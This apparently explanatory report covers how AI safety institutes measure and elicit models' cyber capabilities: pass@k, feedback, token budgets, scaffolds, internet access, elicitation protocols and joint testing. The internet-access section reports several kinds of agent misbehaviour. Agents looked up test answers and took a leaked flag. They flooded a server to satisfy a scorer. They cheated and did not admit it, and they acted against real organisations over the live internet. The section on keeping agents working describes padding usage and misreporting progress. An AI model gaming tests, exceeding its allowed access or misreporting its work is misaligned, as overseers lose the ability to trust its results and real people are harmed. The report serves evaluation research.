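OpenAI's o1, for example, solved a cryptography task called Partial Tenacity in 3 of 10 attempts, a mean success rate of 30%. Its estimated pass@5 is 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Putting the measured 30% into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives only 83%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), which introduced the estimator, showed that this shortcut gives values that are consistently too low. This happens because a chance overestimate of p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

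With k = 1, the formula gives c/n, so "pass@1" averaged over many attempts is the mean success rate. With k = n, it gives 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so one lucky attempt decides the result for that task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for using the estimator: the attempts must be independent, and n should be reasonably large relative to k. Ten submissions within one attempt are not independent. Using ten separate attempts for pass@10 meets the first condition, but because n = k, the estimate is as noisy as the formula allows.

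The gap between the two measures depends on how successes are spread over the tasks. Take 40 tasks with ten attempts at each:

| Chance of success per attempt (invented) | Mean success rate | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | about 40% |
| 100% on two tasks, 0% on the other 38 | 5% | 5% |

In the first case, the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the model should solve about 16 of the 40 tasks at least once. One institute could publish 5%, the success rate per attempt, and another could publish 40%, the share of tasks solved at least once, from the same 400 runs. In the second case, both would publish 5%.

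A mean success rate can't be converted into pass@k without results for each task. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains that a suite's pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k across its tasks, where pᵢ is the chance of solving task i in one attempt. The mean only sets limits on pass@k. If the true mean is 5%, the true pass@10 lies between 5%, when each task is either always solved or never solved, and 40%, when all tasks are equally hard.

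Real suites fall between these extremes. US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) published per-task results from their joint test of o1, in which US AISI ran 40 Cybench tasks ten times each. The model's mean success rate was 34.5% and its pass@10 was 45%. If all tasks had been equally hard, the same mean would have produced a pass@10 of about 98%. The actual pass@10 was much lower because o1 solved at least a dozen tasks every time and failed 22 every time, which left few tasks where extra attempts could help. These results cover one model with a limit of 100 messages per attempt, and the gap between mean and pass@10 could be much wider for a model that solves many hard tasks on only some attempts.

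The choice of measure can also change a ranking. In the same test, an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly higher mean than o1-preview (26.2% against 25.8%) but a lower pass@10 (32.5% against 35%). Those differences are far smaller than the margins of error, so they are weak evidence of which model was better. The effect of the measure is clearer in UK AISI's part of the test, which included a small set of operating-system tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. On those tasks, o1 and the older Sonnet both had a pass@10 of 60%, but o1's mean success rate was 60% and Sonnet's was 13%. The models would have been equally useful to someone with ten attempts at each task, but o1 would have been much more useful to someone with only one.

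More attempts per task reduce only part of the uncertainty. If a model has a 5% chance of success on every task, one attempt at each of 40 tasks gives a mean with a standard error of 3.4 points, and ten attempts at each reduce it to 1.1. This is enough to compare two prompts on the same 40 tasks. But to estimate how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, a tester also has to allow for the choice of tasks. The mean for o1 had a standard error of 7.1 points even after 400 attempts, mostly because some tasks were easy for it and others impossible. Adding tasks would have reduced that error far more than adding attempts.

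### Which measure suits which attacker

Institutes report pass@k because many attackers can retry. In an earlier joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that a user can often check quickly whether an agent has succeeded and rerun it until it does. k then represents the number of attempts an attacker can make, so pass@10 understates the danger from someone who can make a thousand.

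On a single long task, one success can decide the conclusion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that the Chinese model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 1 of 10 attempts. It concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. The most capable American models had completed the same task in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. All of these models would have a pass@10 of 100% on this task, although their mean success rates range from 10% to 70%.

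One success shows that a model can do something, but a test of only ten attempts could easily have missed it. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, all ten attempts will fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the institutes would have had no complete attack to report. They also published the average step reached (17 of 32 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the leading American models), which depends less on whether any one attempt completes the attack.

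Pass@k is also realistic only if an attacker can retry with little effort or risk. An attacker who looks for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail a hundred times without anyone noticing. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the attack, so the mean success rate is the better guide. The Last Ones has no active defenders and doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm, so its results are weak evidence of how many tries an attacker would get in practice.

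Published results use different measures of success, even within one institute. UK AISI's headline figures for o1 in 2024 were pass@10, including 79% on tasks for technically skilled people without security training. Its 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview instead plotted average success rates on capture-the-flag tasks. Adding the 79% to the 2026 chart would make o1 look too strong.

CAISI's scoring rules vary by benchmark. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the score is the share of flags captured on one security benchmark, the share of tasks solved on another, and the maximum share of hidden test cases passed on a software benchmark. CAISI doesn't report how many attempts each task got. On the 285 capture-the-flag tasks of CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% with a standard error of 2.9 points, which is what 285 results of either 0 or 1 would produce (√(0.393 × 0.607 / 285)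 ≈ 0.029). This is consistent with one attempt per task, but also with several attempts where any success counts. CAISI (2026) also gives no number of attempts in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but warns that it averages scores on one reasoning benchmark differently from the benchmark's official method.

Reporting both the mean and pass@k takes almost no extra work, since both can be calculated from the same runs. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* shows how to make Inspect record the mean and pass@5 from one set of five runs. A table of successes per task is better still, because other institutes can use it to calculate pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts.

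### Several submissions within one attempt

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a model gains when it can keep submitting answers within an attempt. They compared the share of attempts that were correct at the first submission with the share that had produced a correct answer by the end. The table separates attempts with correctness feedback from those without. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, they counted an answer as correct if it scored above the median.

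| Benchmark | Average gain (points) | With feedback | Without feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (with / without feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +17.3 | +25.2 | +9.3 | 13 / 12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +14.4 | +16.0 | +12.7 | 3 / 4 |
| HealthBench | +14.2 | +15.7 | +12.7 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | +10.4 | +12.4 | +8.4 | 5 / 14 |
| FrontierMath | +6.4 | +7.5 | +5.3 | 3 / 3 |

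Gains were larger with feedback on every benchmark, but its effect on eventual success was statistically significant only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Among successful attempts, feedback didn't reliably reduce the number of submissions before the first correct answer, and on those two benchmarks, attempts with feedback took slightly more submissions. Feedback seems to help mainly by keeping the agent searching when it would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

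The gains without feedback also depend on a generous scoring rule, which counted an attempt as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A user who can't tell which of a dozen answers is right would probably take the first or the last. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or only the last submission, results fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Results didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept a correct answer once they had it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

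### When correctness feedback is realistic

Feedback inflates a score when it gives the agent information that a real user wouldn't have. Multiple-choice questions are the extreme case, because a model that knows nothing can get every four-option question right within four submissions if it is told when an answer is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues therefore removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The remaining questions are much harder to guess, but the 25-point gain still requires an examiner who already knows the answers and will mark a dozen submissions.

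An attacker often gets similar feedback from the target. For example, the attacker can see whether an exploit opened a file and adjust the next attempt. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where the outside world already provides a check, such as running code, verifying a formal proof or reading a tool's output. UK AISI's documentation for Inspect gives the example of an engineer who tries several fixes for a bug and runs tests after each. In their 2024 tests, US AISI and UK AISI let agents continue after a wrong answer only on certain tasks where a user could easily tell whether the agent had succeeded.

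Even in software, the tester's checks can reveal more than a user's would. CAISI scores its software benchmark PortBench with hidden test cases. An agent told after every submission whether it had passed them would have information that an engineer with only their own tests lacks. The problem is greater in biology. Someone who follows a model's advice on growing a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether it was right, and can't repeat that for every suggestion. Allowing a single submission, or a few without feedback, would better match that person's situation.

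On capture-the-flag tasks, a model can't guess a long random flag, so learning that a flag is wrong reveals little about the right one, but the agent does learn that it should keep going. UK AISI's large-budget security tests gave the model this feedback. McFadyen and colleagues had no matching runs without it, so their study can't show how much the feedback helped. An institute that ends the attempt at the first wrong flag could get lower scores than UK AISI with the same model and token budget.

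### One long attempt or several short ones

Ten attempts of 5 million tokens each can use as many tokens as one attempt of 50 million. To compare pass@10 fairly with a single attempt, a tester has to give both the same total. Suppose a model solves a task 40% of the time in one long attempt. Ten short attempts do equally well if each succeeds with probability p, where

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.40, so p ≈ 5%.

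The short attempts are more likely to produce at least one success than the long attempt if each has more than an eighth of the long attempt's chance of success. But if a tenth of the tokens is too few to solve the task, adding short attempts achieves almost nothing.

For this comparison, McFadyen and colleagues divided each benchmark's maximum budget among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The last column shows the total budget at which ten short attempts began to beat one long attempt.

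| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten short attempts lead from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

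Short attempts helped most on the two benchmarks without tools, where a model can produce a complete answer with few tokens. On the other three, where an agent first has to explore files or run programs, short attempts helped only near the maximum budget. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long attempt.

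Grading errors may account for part of the HealthBench gain. A language model graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with two stronger graders, it scored 17% of the answers more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out. That is true of a mean score, but pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten answers reaches the passing score, so an answer scored too high can add a success, while one scored too low often makes no difference. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is less likely to come from grading errors, because the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

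None of the five benchmarks in this comparison tests hacking. On a long attack such as The Last Ones, splitting 100 million tokens evenly among ten attempts would give each one 10 million, far less than the 30 million or more that complete attacks have needed. On shorter security tasks, splitting the budget could well raise the score.

Other research also finds that the better choice depends on the task. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares eight quick answers with one long piece of reasoning on three sets of programming problems. The quick answers scored 1.3 points higher on one set, 1.3 points lower on another and almost the same on the third. *MolmoWeb* (2026) reports that making four parallel attempts instead of one raised scores on web-browsing tasks by more than 20 points.

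Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that parallel attempts are of limited use when agents fail to pick out the correct result. Taking the most common answer doesn't always solve this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that on long tasks with many sequential steps, a majority vote over parallel answers helped only slightly, and much less than spending the same number of tokens on reasoning. An attacker with a working exploit doesn't have this problem, because they can see from the target which attempt worked.

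A tester can also combine the two approaches. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 100 agents into ten teams whose members worked together, and kept the best team's result. The teams beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 long tasks tested, which included exploit development. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. A tester who considers only one long attempt or many separate ones may therefore still underelicit the model.

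## Choosing the scaffold, the tools and the prompts

A tester can add to the basic loop of prompt, tool call and result, for example by using a team of agents. Any addition can change the score, even though the model stays the same.

A planning step makes the model write down an approach before it runs any commands. This helps a model that would otherwise act on its first idea and overlook the rest. But the plan may rest on a wrong guess. In the shop website example, a model given only the address might plan an attack on the login page and stick to it long after the search box looks more promising.

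Compaction makes room for further steps and clears away old output that might distract the agent. But the summary may omit something the agent needs later, such as a password from a file it read in the first few minutes.

Many scaffolds also retry commands that fail because of a network fault, and return malformed tool calls to the model with an explanation. Without these features, a misplaced bracket can end an attempt at a task the model could have solved. But a scaffold that retries too many times wastes the token budget on a command that will never work.

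Sub-agents are extra copies of the model, each with its own instructions and its own record. One can look for flaws in the website while another studies the server, and neither has to read the other's output. Every copy uses tokens, and details can get lost because the main agent usually sees only the sub-agents' reports.

### Three scaffolds on the same tasks

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured how much such differences matter. GAIA is a public benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace tested five models on 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the middle one, with three attempts at each question. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

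Each model worked in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the standard loop, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, one copy of the model divides up the task, another carries out the parts, and a third reviews the work and can ask for changes. In the plan-then-execute scaffold, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then receives that plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

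The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold. It leaves out runs spoiled by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | Gap at Level 1 (points) | Gap at Level 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The largest gap is at Level 2, where Opus 4.7 scores 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 56% with ReAct. Starace concludes that scores from a single scaffold are "scaffold-conditional estimates", which is the same idea that the notation S(m, p) expresses.

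The smallest gaps may be mostly chance. Each gap is the best score minus the worst, which can't be negative, so random variation would produce a gap of a few points even among three equally good scaffolds.

The largest gaps involve the ReAct agents, which had different tools from the other two scaffolds. They had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor, so part of Opus's 28-point gap may come from the tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, which makes them a cleaner comparison. At Level 2, Gemini scored 86.0% with plan-then-execute and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater, a difference of about 11 points from the scaffold's structure alone. At Level 1, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and 84.3% respectively.

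A scaffold that works well for one model can work badly for another. Plan-then-execute was Gemini's best scaffold at Level 2 but Haiku's worst at Level 1, where Haiku got only 22.6% of answers right.

Extra effort doesn't explain the advantage of the structured scaffolds. At Level 2, ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls and about 4,800 tokens per attempt, compared with 6.4 calls and 2,900 tokens for plan-then-execute. Agents in the structured scaffolds also recovered more often from failed tool calls. Among Level 2 attempts with a failed call, 38% of those in ReAct still ended with a correct answer, compared with 51% in plan-then-execute and 57% in planner-actor-rater. Starace suggests that the rater may catch errors, or that a written plan may survive a failed step, but tested neither explanation.

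Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. The three Anthropic models fit that prediction at Level 1, where the gap between scaffolds shrinks from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but at Level 2 Opus has the largest gap. One plausible reason is that Opus already answered 83% of Level 1 questions correctly with ReAct, so a better scaffold could add little. If so, scaffold effects would shrink on tasks a model has nearly mastered but stay large on those it still finds hard, which are usually the ones that matter when testing for dangerous abilities.

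This evidence is enough to reject the assumption that better models need less elicitation, but not to show that they need more. GPT-5.5 is also a leading model, and its gap at Level 2 was only 6 points. The three Anthropic models are contemporaries of different sizes, so they are an imperfect substitute for successive generations. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A model that reasons at length before acting does some of its own planning, so it might gain less from a scaffold that forces it to plan.

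Other studies that Starace cites found effects of very different sizes. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 33% on a set of software tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Gringras (2026) ran more than 62,000 trials on safety benchmarks and found that scaffolds made little difference when the question format stayed the same.

### Getting an agent to keep trying

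A large token budget helps little if the agent stops early. In a 2026 case study on optimisation tasks, changes to the prompt and the scaffold roughly doubled performance, partly by making the agent work longer. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to write instructions that would make a smaller model produce poems a judge liked. It could learn the judge's taste only by having poems scored, up to a fixed limit, and its final score came from new poems. By default, the agent used a smaller share of the limit when the limit was higher.

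The most effective addition to the prompt was a statement that the agent could learn the judge's taste and that near-perfect scores were possible. The agent then learned more from each scored poem, though it didn't ask for more of them. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and an allowance of 1,000 poems, this addition alone raised the score from 0.13 to 0.41 on the study's scale.

The best scaffold changes kept the agent's record short. One compacted it every 40,000 tokens. Another shut the agent down whenever it submitted an answer, then started a new agent in the same workspace with a summary from the previous one.

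Pushing the agent to continue worked badly. When the scaffold withheld the final test until the agent had used 95% of its allowance, the agent sent large batches of poems from old instructions for scoring just to reach 95%. When the scaffold responded to every submission by telling the agent to work harder, the agent said in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of its allowance left on average. A more elaborate scaffold, in which a manager assigned work to sub-agents, did not improve results.

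Part of the gain came from using more tokens. With an allowance of 1,000 poems, the agents with short records used about 2.4 times as many tokens as those with the same prompt and an ordinary scaffold, so a tester who capped tokens tightly would see less improvement. The doubling also may not carry over to security tests, because these tasks are unusual in giving a graded score for every try, whereas an agent looking for a flag may get no sign of progress for hours.

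An institute may underelicit a model if it doesn't tell the agent that it can succeed. Doing so might look like an unfair hint, because the tester knows that a capture-the-flag task has a solution, while an attacker doesn't know whether a real network has a way in. But an attacker can tell the model that there is a way in without knowing whether that's true.

### One scaffold for all models or the best for each

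Using the same scaffold for every model makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. It also takes less work than tailoring a scaffold to each one, and another institute can reproduce the result by running the same code. Evaluators who tailor scaffolds tend to put more work into some models than others. Starace notes that METR, in its research on time horizons, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less for the others.

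The case for tailoring is that a common scaffold can favour some models over others, as prompts P and Q did in the invented example. The table compares the three companies' leading models on GAIA's Level 2, again without the spoiled runs. Figures marked "about" come from Starace's reported differences between scaffolds.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% |
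| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about 69% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 76% | about 78% |

An institute that used ReAct for every model would rank Opus last, and one that used planner-actor-rater for every model would rank it first.

That reversal depends on how the tester handles technical failures. If the affected runs count as wrong answers, Opus scores about 70% with planner-actor-rater and stays last. The failures mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two structured scaffolds, so counting them as wrong answers halves Opus's scaffold gap at Level 2, from 28 points to 14. Excluding the affected runs seems fairer, since the failures were unrelated to the model's ability, but the remaining questions may be easier or harder than those excluded.

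Rankings may usually be more stable than this. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026), covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the order of the models stable. Using the same scaffold for every model is therefore reasonable for tracking progress or ranking models that are far apart, but unreliable for ranking close competitors. It is even less suitable for deciding whether a model falls below a danger threshold, because an attacker will pick a scaffold that suits the model.

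An institute can do both if it runs every model in the common scaffold and then spends an equal, stated amount of effort improving each model's setup. If that takes too many resources, Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold. If the score barely changes, the choice of scaffold probably matters little for that model, but a 20-point change means the headline figure depends heavily on it. Testers in the Network's joint exercise also varied tools and prompts for similar reasons.

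A bad choice can also waste money. At Level 2, a correct answer cost an estimated $0.23 from Gemini with plan-then-execute and $1.20 from Sonnet with planner-actor-rater, based on token counts. Prices change, but these estimates show that an expensive scaffold doesn't guarantee better elicitation.

### Internet access

Tools affect scores as much as scaffolds do, and deciding whether to allow internet access is especially difficult. An agent with internet access can read manuals, download attack tools and look up known flaws, as a real attacker would. But it can also find the answers to the test, as o3 and GPT-5 did on Cybench.

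Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up CAISI's search of its old transcripts, call this solution contamination, which occurs when the agent gets information that reveals the solution and that it wouldn't have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. At least 0.3% of the Cybench runs that CAISI searched succeeded in this way.

That average is small, but the effect on one model's score can be larger, depending on the scoring rule. GPT-5 had three such successes on a set of 40 tasks. If it made ten attempts at each task, those three successes would add less than one percentage point to its mean success rate (3/400). Pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, so three looked-up flags on different tasks could add as much as 7.5 points (3/40).

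Testers sometimes allow internet access for routine needs such as installing packages. CAISI left it on for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, because agents had to do this. In 2 of 498 tasks, o3 used the connection to read a newer version of the code in which someone had already fixed the bug.

Agents can still find unintended solutions without internet access. CAISI found that agents had taken a Cybench flag from a configuration file accidentally left within their reach. In CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a specific flaw in a server, and the scorer checks for an effect such as the server becoming unresponsive. Some agents instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. At least 4.8% of runs on that benchmark succeeded by such means, a far higher share than succeeded on Cybench by looking up answers.

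In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that models didn't reliably admit to it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates aren't comparable with CAISI's, because UK AISI defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, while CAISI counted only cheating that led to a successful solution.

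UK AISI gave agents internet access as standard in its cyber tests, to match what a capable human attacker could use. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge, agents had used the live internet to take unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in these tests.

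Removing internet access is sensible for safety, but it means UK AISI's new results aren't directly comparable with its earlier ones. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 public tasks with internet access and 52 without. If the transcripts show that it looked up the answers to three of the eight extra tasks, those three successes didn't reflect its skill. Leaving chance aside, the other five are tasks it could solve with a manual or a downloaded tool, and an attacker would have both. The offline score therefore leaves out some real ability as well as the looked-up answers. On private tasks with no published solutions, most of the drop is probably real ability that the offline test doesn't measure.

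Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports a similar worry among some security experts, who argue that sealing models off may make their true capabilities harder to understand. Putting copies of manuals, packages and common attack tools inside the sandbox would partly address this. UK AISI could also rerun a few older models under the new restrictions to connect the old results with the new ones. Without these reruns, a newer model might score no higher than its predecessor only because losing internet access offset its improvement.

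### UK AISI's elicitation protocol

Testers have so many scaffolds, tools and prompts to choose from that they can easily find a combination that scores well by luck. UK AISI's elicitation protocol, a checklist from July 2025, is meant to make the search more rigorous and its results easier to compare. The institute treats some of the checklist, especially the more intuitive parts, as norms that will change with experience.

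The tester begins with a baseline to measure improvements against, such as the model in a plain ReAct loop with a short prompt. The tester then decides what kind of analysis the experiment will support, in practice by stating a hypothesis, such as that a planning step will raise the success rate on tasks that take an expert more than four hours. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) describes a stricter version, preregistration, in which the team approves its experiments and a draft of the report before it starts work with the model.

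Starace's study shows why a written hypothesis helps. Starace predicted that plan-then-execute would do especially well on tasks with attached documents. Only one of ten combinations of model and level supported this, and that support disappeared when Starace removed the spoiled runs. A researcher with no recorded prediction could have presented the one favourable result as a discovery.

The tester then divides the tasks into three sets with no overlap. The Network, which refers readers to UK AISI's protocol for the details, suggests these sizes as a starting point:

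| Set | Use | Suggested size | Example with 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Trying things by hand and reading what the model does | 2–5 tasks | 4 |
| Tuning | Comparing prompts, tools and settings | 70–80% | 72 |
| Evaluation | Producing the final score | 20–30% | 24 |

A pilot study on the exploratory set should reveal obvious failures, such as an agent that never calls its tools. The Network also suggests using this set to check that the model performs roughly as its developer reports, since a large shortfall may mean the provider is running a degraded version.

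Researchers do most of this work on the tuning set. UK AISI's checklist includes fixing egregious failures, making sure the agent uses its tools properly, and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. Guidelines from METR (2024) separate spurious failures from real ones. If a test machine crashes, the tester can repair it and run the task again, even during the final test. If the agent misreads the output of a command, the tester should try to fix that on the tuning set but must let any such failure in the final test stand.

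Only when tuning is over does the tester run the evaluation set. The Network calls tuning on the tasks that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. An invented example shows how large the error can be. A test has 50 tasks, and the model has a 40% chance of solving each one, whatever the prompt. With one attempt per task, the score has a standard error of about 7 points (√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069). A tester tries ten prompts on these tasks and reports the best result. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the tester can expect to report

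40 + 1.54 × 6.9 ≈ 51%.

All the prompts were equally good, so the extra 11 points are luck. The more prompts the tester tries, the worse the error gets:

| Prompts tried on the final tasks | Expected best score | Expected score of the same prompt on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 44% | 40% |
| 10 | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | 56% | 40% |

More attempts per task would reduce this kind of inflation, but they wouldn't help if the tester had read the failed runs and added advice that fits those tasks, such as a reminder to try malformed text in search boxes. That prompt really works better on the 50 tasks, but much of the benefit may vanish on others. Developing the prompt on one set of tasks and testing it on another guards against both problems.

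Finally, the tester records every setting tried, including the discarded ones, and the reasons for the final choice. UK AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, partly to spare colleagues from repeating failed experiments. The record also lets outsiders judge how hard the institute tried to elicit the model's capabilities, because a reader who sees only the winning prompt can't tell whether it was the best of two or the best of fifty.

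The three-way split has a serious drawback for security tests, because their task sets are small. Splitting UK AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would leave only 14 to 21 for evaluation. At a 40% success rate and one attempt per task, the standard error would be 11 to 13 points, as large as many of the scaffold effects the tester hopes to detect. The Network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of a set usually matters more. A tester with few tasks could tune on a public benchmark and save the private tasks for the final score, provided the two are similar enough. A cyber range such as The Last Ones can't be split, because its 32 steps form a single attack. The tester would have to tune on a different range.

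## Running one test in several institutes

Even institutes that follow the same elicitation checklist can use different prompts, scaffolds and budgets. To find out how much this matters, several institutes have to test the same model on the same tasks. By October 2026 the Network had published three joint testing exercises, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member institute did in them. Singapore and South Korea have also run a separate joint test, in which each institute used its own set-up.

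### From separate choices to a common set-up

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, on three benchmarks, none of which involved agents. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMMLU contains knowledge questions in fourteen languages, and SQuAD2.0 tests whether a model invents answers that a given text doesn't contain. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that these benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model, but its members wanted to learn how to run a test together.

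The three teams met every week and recorded their choices of prompts and settings, such as temperature. According to NIST's fact sheet on the Network's launch (2024), the pilot raised the problem that small differences in method and techniques for optimising the model can affect results. NIST gave no figures for these effects and didn't say which choice mattered most. The pilot is therefore a warning that set-ups matter even in simple question-and-answer tests, but nobody can use it to convert one institute's score into another's.

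For the second exercise, published in February 2025, the members agreed on prompts for the cybersecurity tests before starting. Britain ran the French model Mistral Large on Cybench and on an internal French benchmark, with a temperature of 1, a limit of 100 messages and ten attempts per task. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the early agreement saved time members might otherwise have spent reconciling their interpretations of the results. It also recommends that everyone use a common test format and the same scaffolding.

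Its other two lessons concern scoring. Singapore had tested two models in ten languages and used another language model to grade the answers. Members then checked the grades in the languages they knew. In six of the languages, the grader disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time, and in Japanese it disagreed 18.9% of the time. The Network concluded that tests in several languages need human reviewers and that graders need more detailed criteria. Without them, two institutes could score the same answers differently.

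Australia and Japan also repeated some of Singapore's tests on their own systems, in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese, to see whether the computing environment affected the results. Repeating a test shows whether its result holds at another institute, but it shows less about what would happen if that institute had also chosen its own prompts.

### The third exercise

The Network published the results of its third exercise in July 2025 and a full report in January 2026. All ten members except the United States took part, and this time they tested agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) explains that the main aim was to improve testing methods rather than to rank models.

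Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, where the choice of grader also made a large difference. Adan and colleagues report that automated graders disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on which model did the grading.

The UK led the other half, on cybersecurity, where this problem mostly disappears because a program can check each flag. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, known only as Model E and Model F, on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional competitions, and Intercode has 79 tasks.

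All three institutes used an implementation of Cybench and accompanying agents that the American centre had written. Sharing the code removes a common source of confusion, because two testers can run the same benchmark under very different protocols. *Cybench* (2024) limited agents to 15 steps without guidance and a memory of only the last three. The paper warned against directly comparing its results with those of the American and British institutes, which had tested agents on the same tasks under different conditions.

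The institutes began with a shared baseline and then changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Baseline | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15 |
| Attempts per task | 10 | Other numbers, by extrapolation |
| Token budget | 2.5 million | 5 million, and other budgets by extrapolation |
| Tools | Command line and Python | Changes to a single tool |
| Agent prompt | Standard prompt | Alternative prompts |

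They ran the alternative prompts at a temperature of 1.0 and compared them with a baseline at the same temperature. Otherwise, they couldn't have told whether a change in the score came from the prompt or the temperature.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports that the choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success rates. Changing the prompt or a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token budget barely raised success rates.

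A benchmark effect of that size makes it hard to compare institutes by their headline figures for "cyber capability". If one institute reports a success rate on Intercode and another reports one on Cybench, the difference may come mostly from the tasks, even if the institutes carefully match temperatures and prompts.

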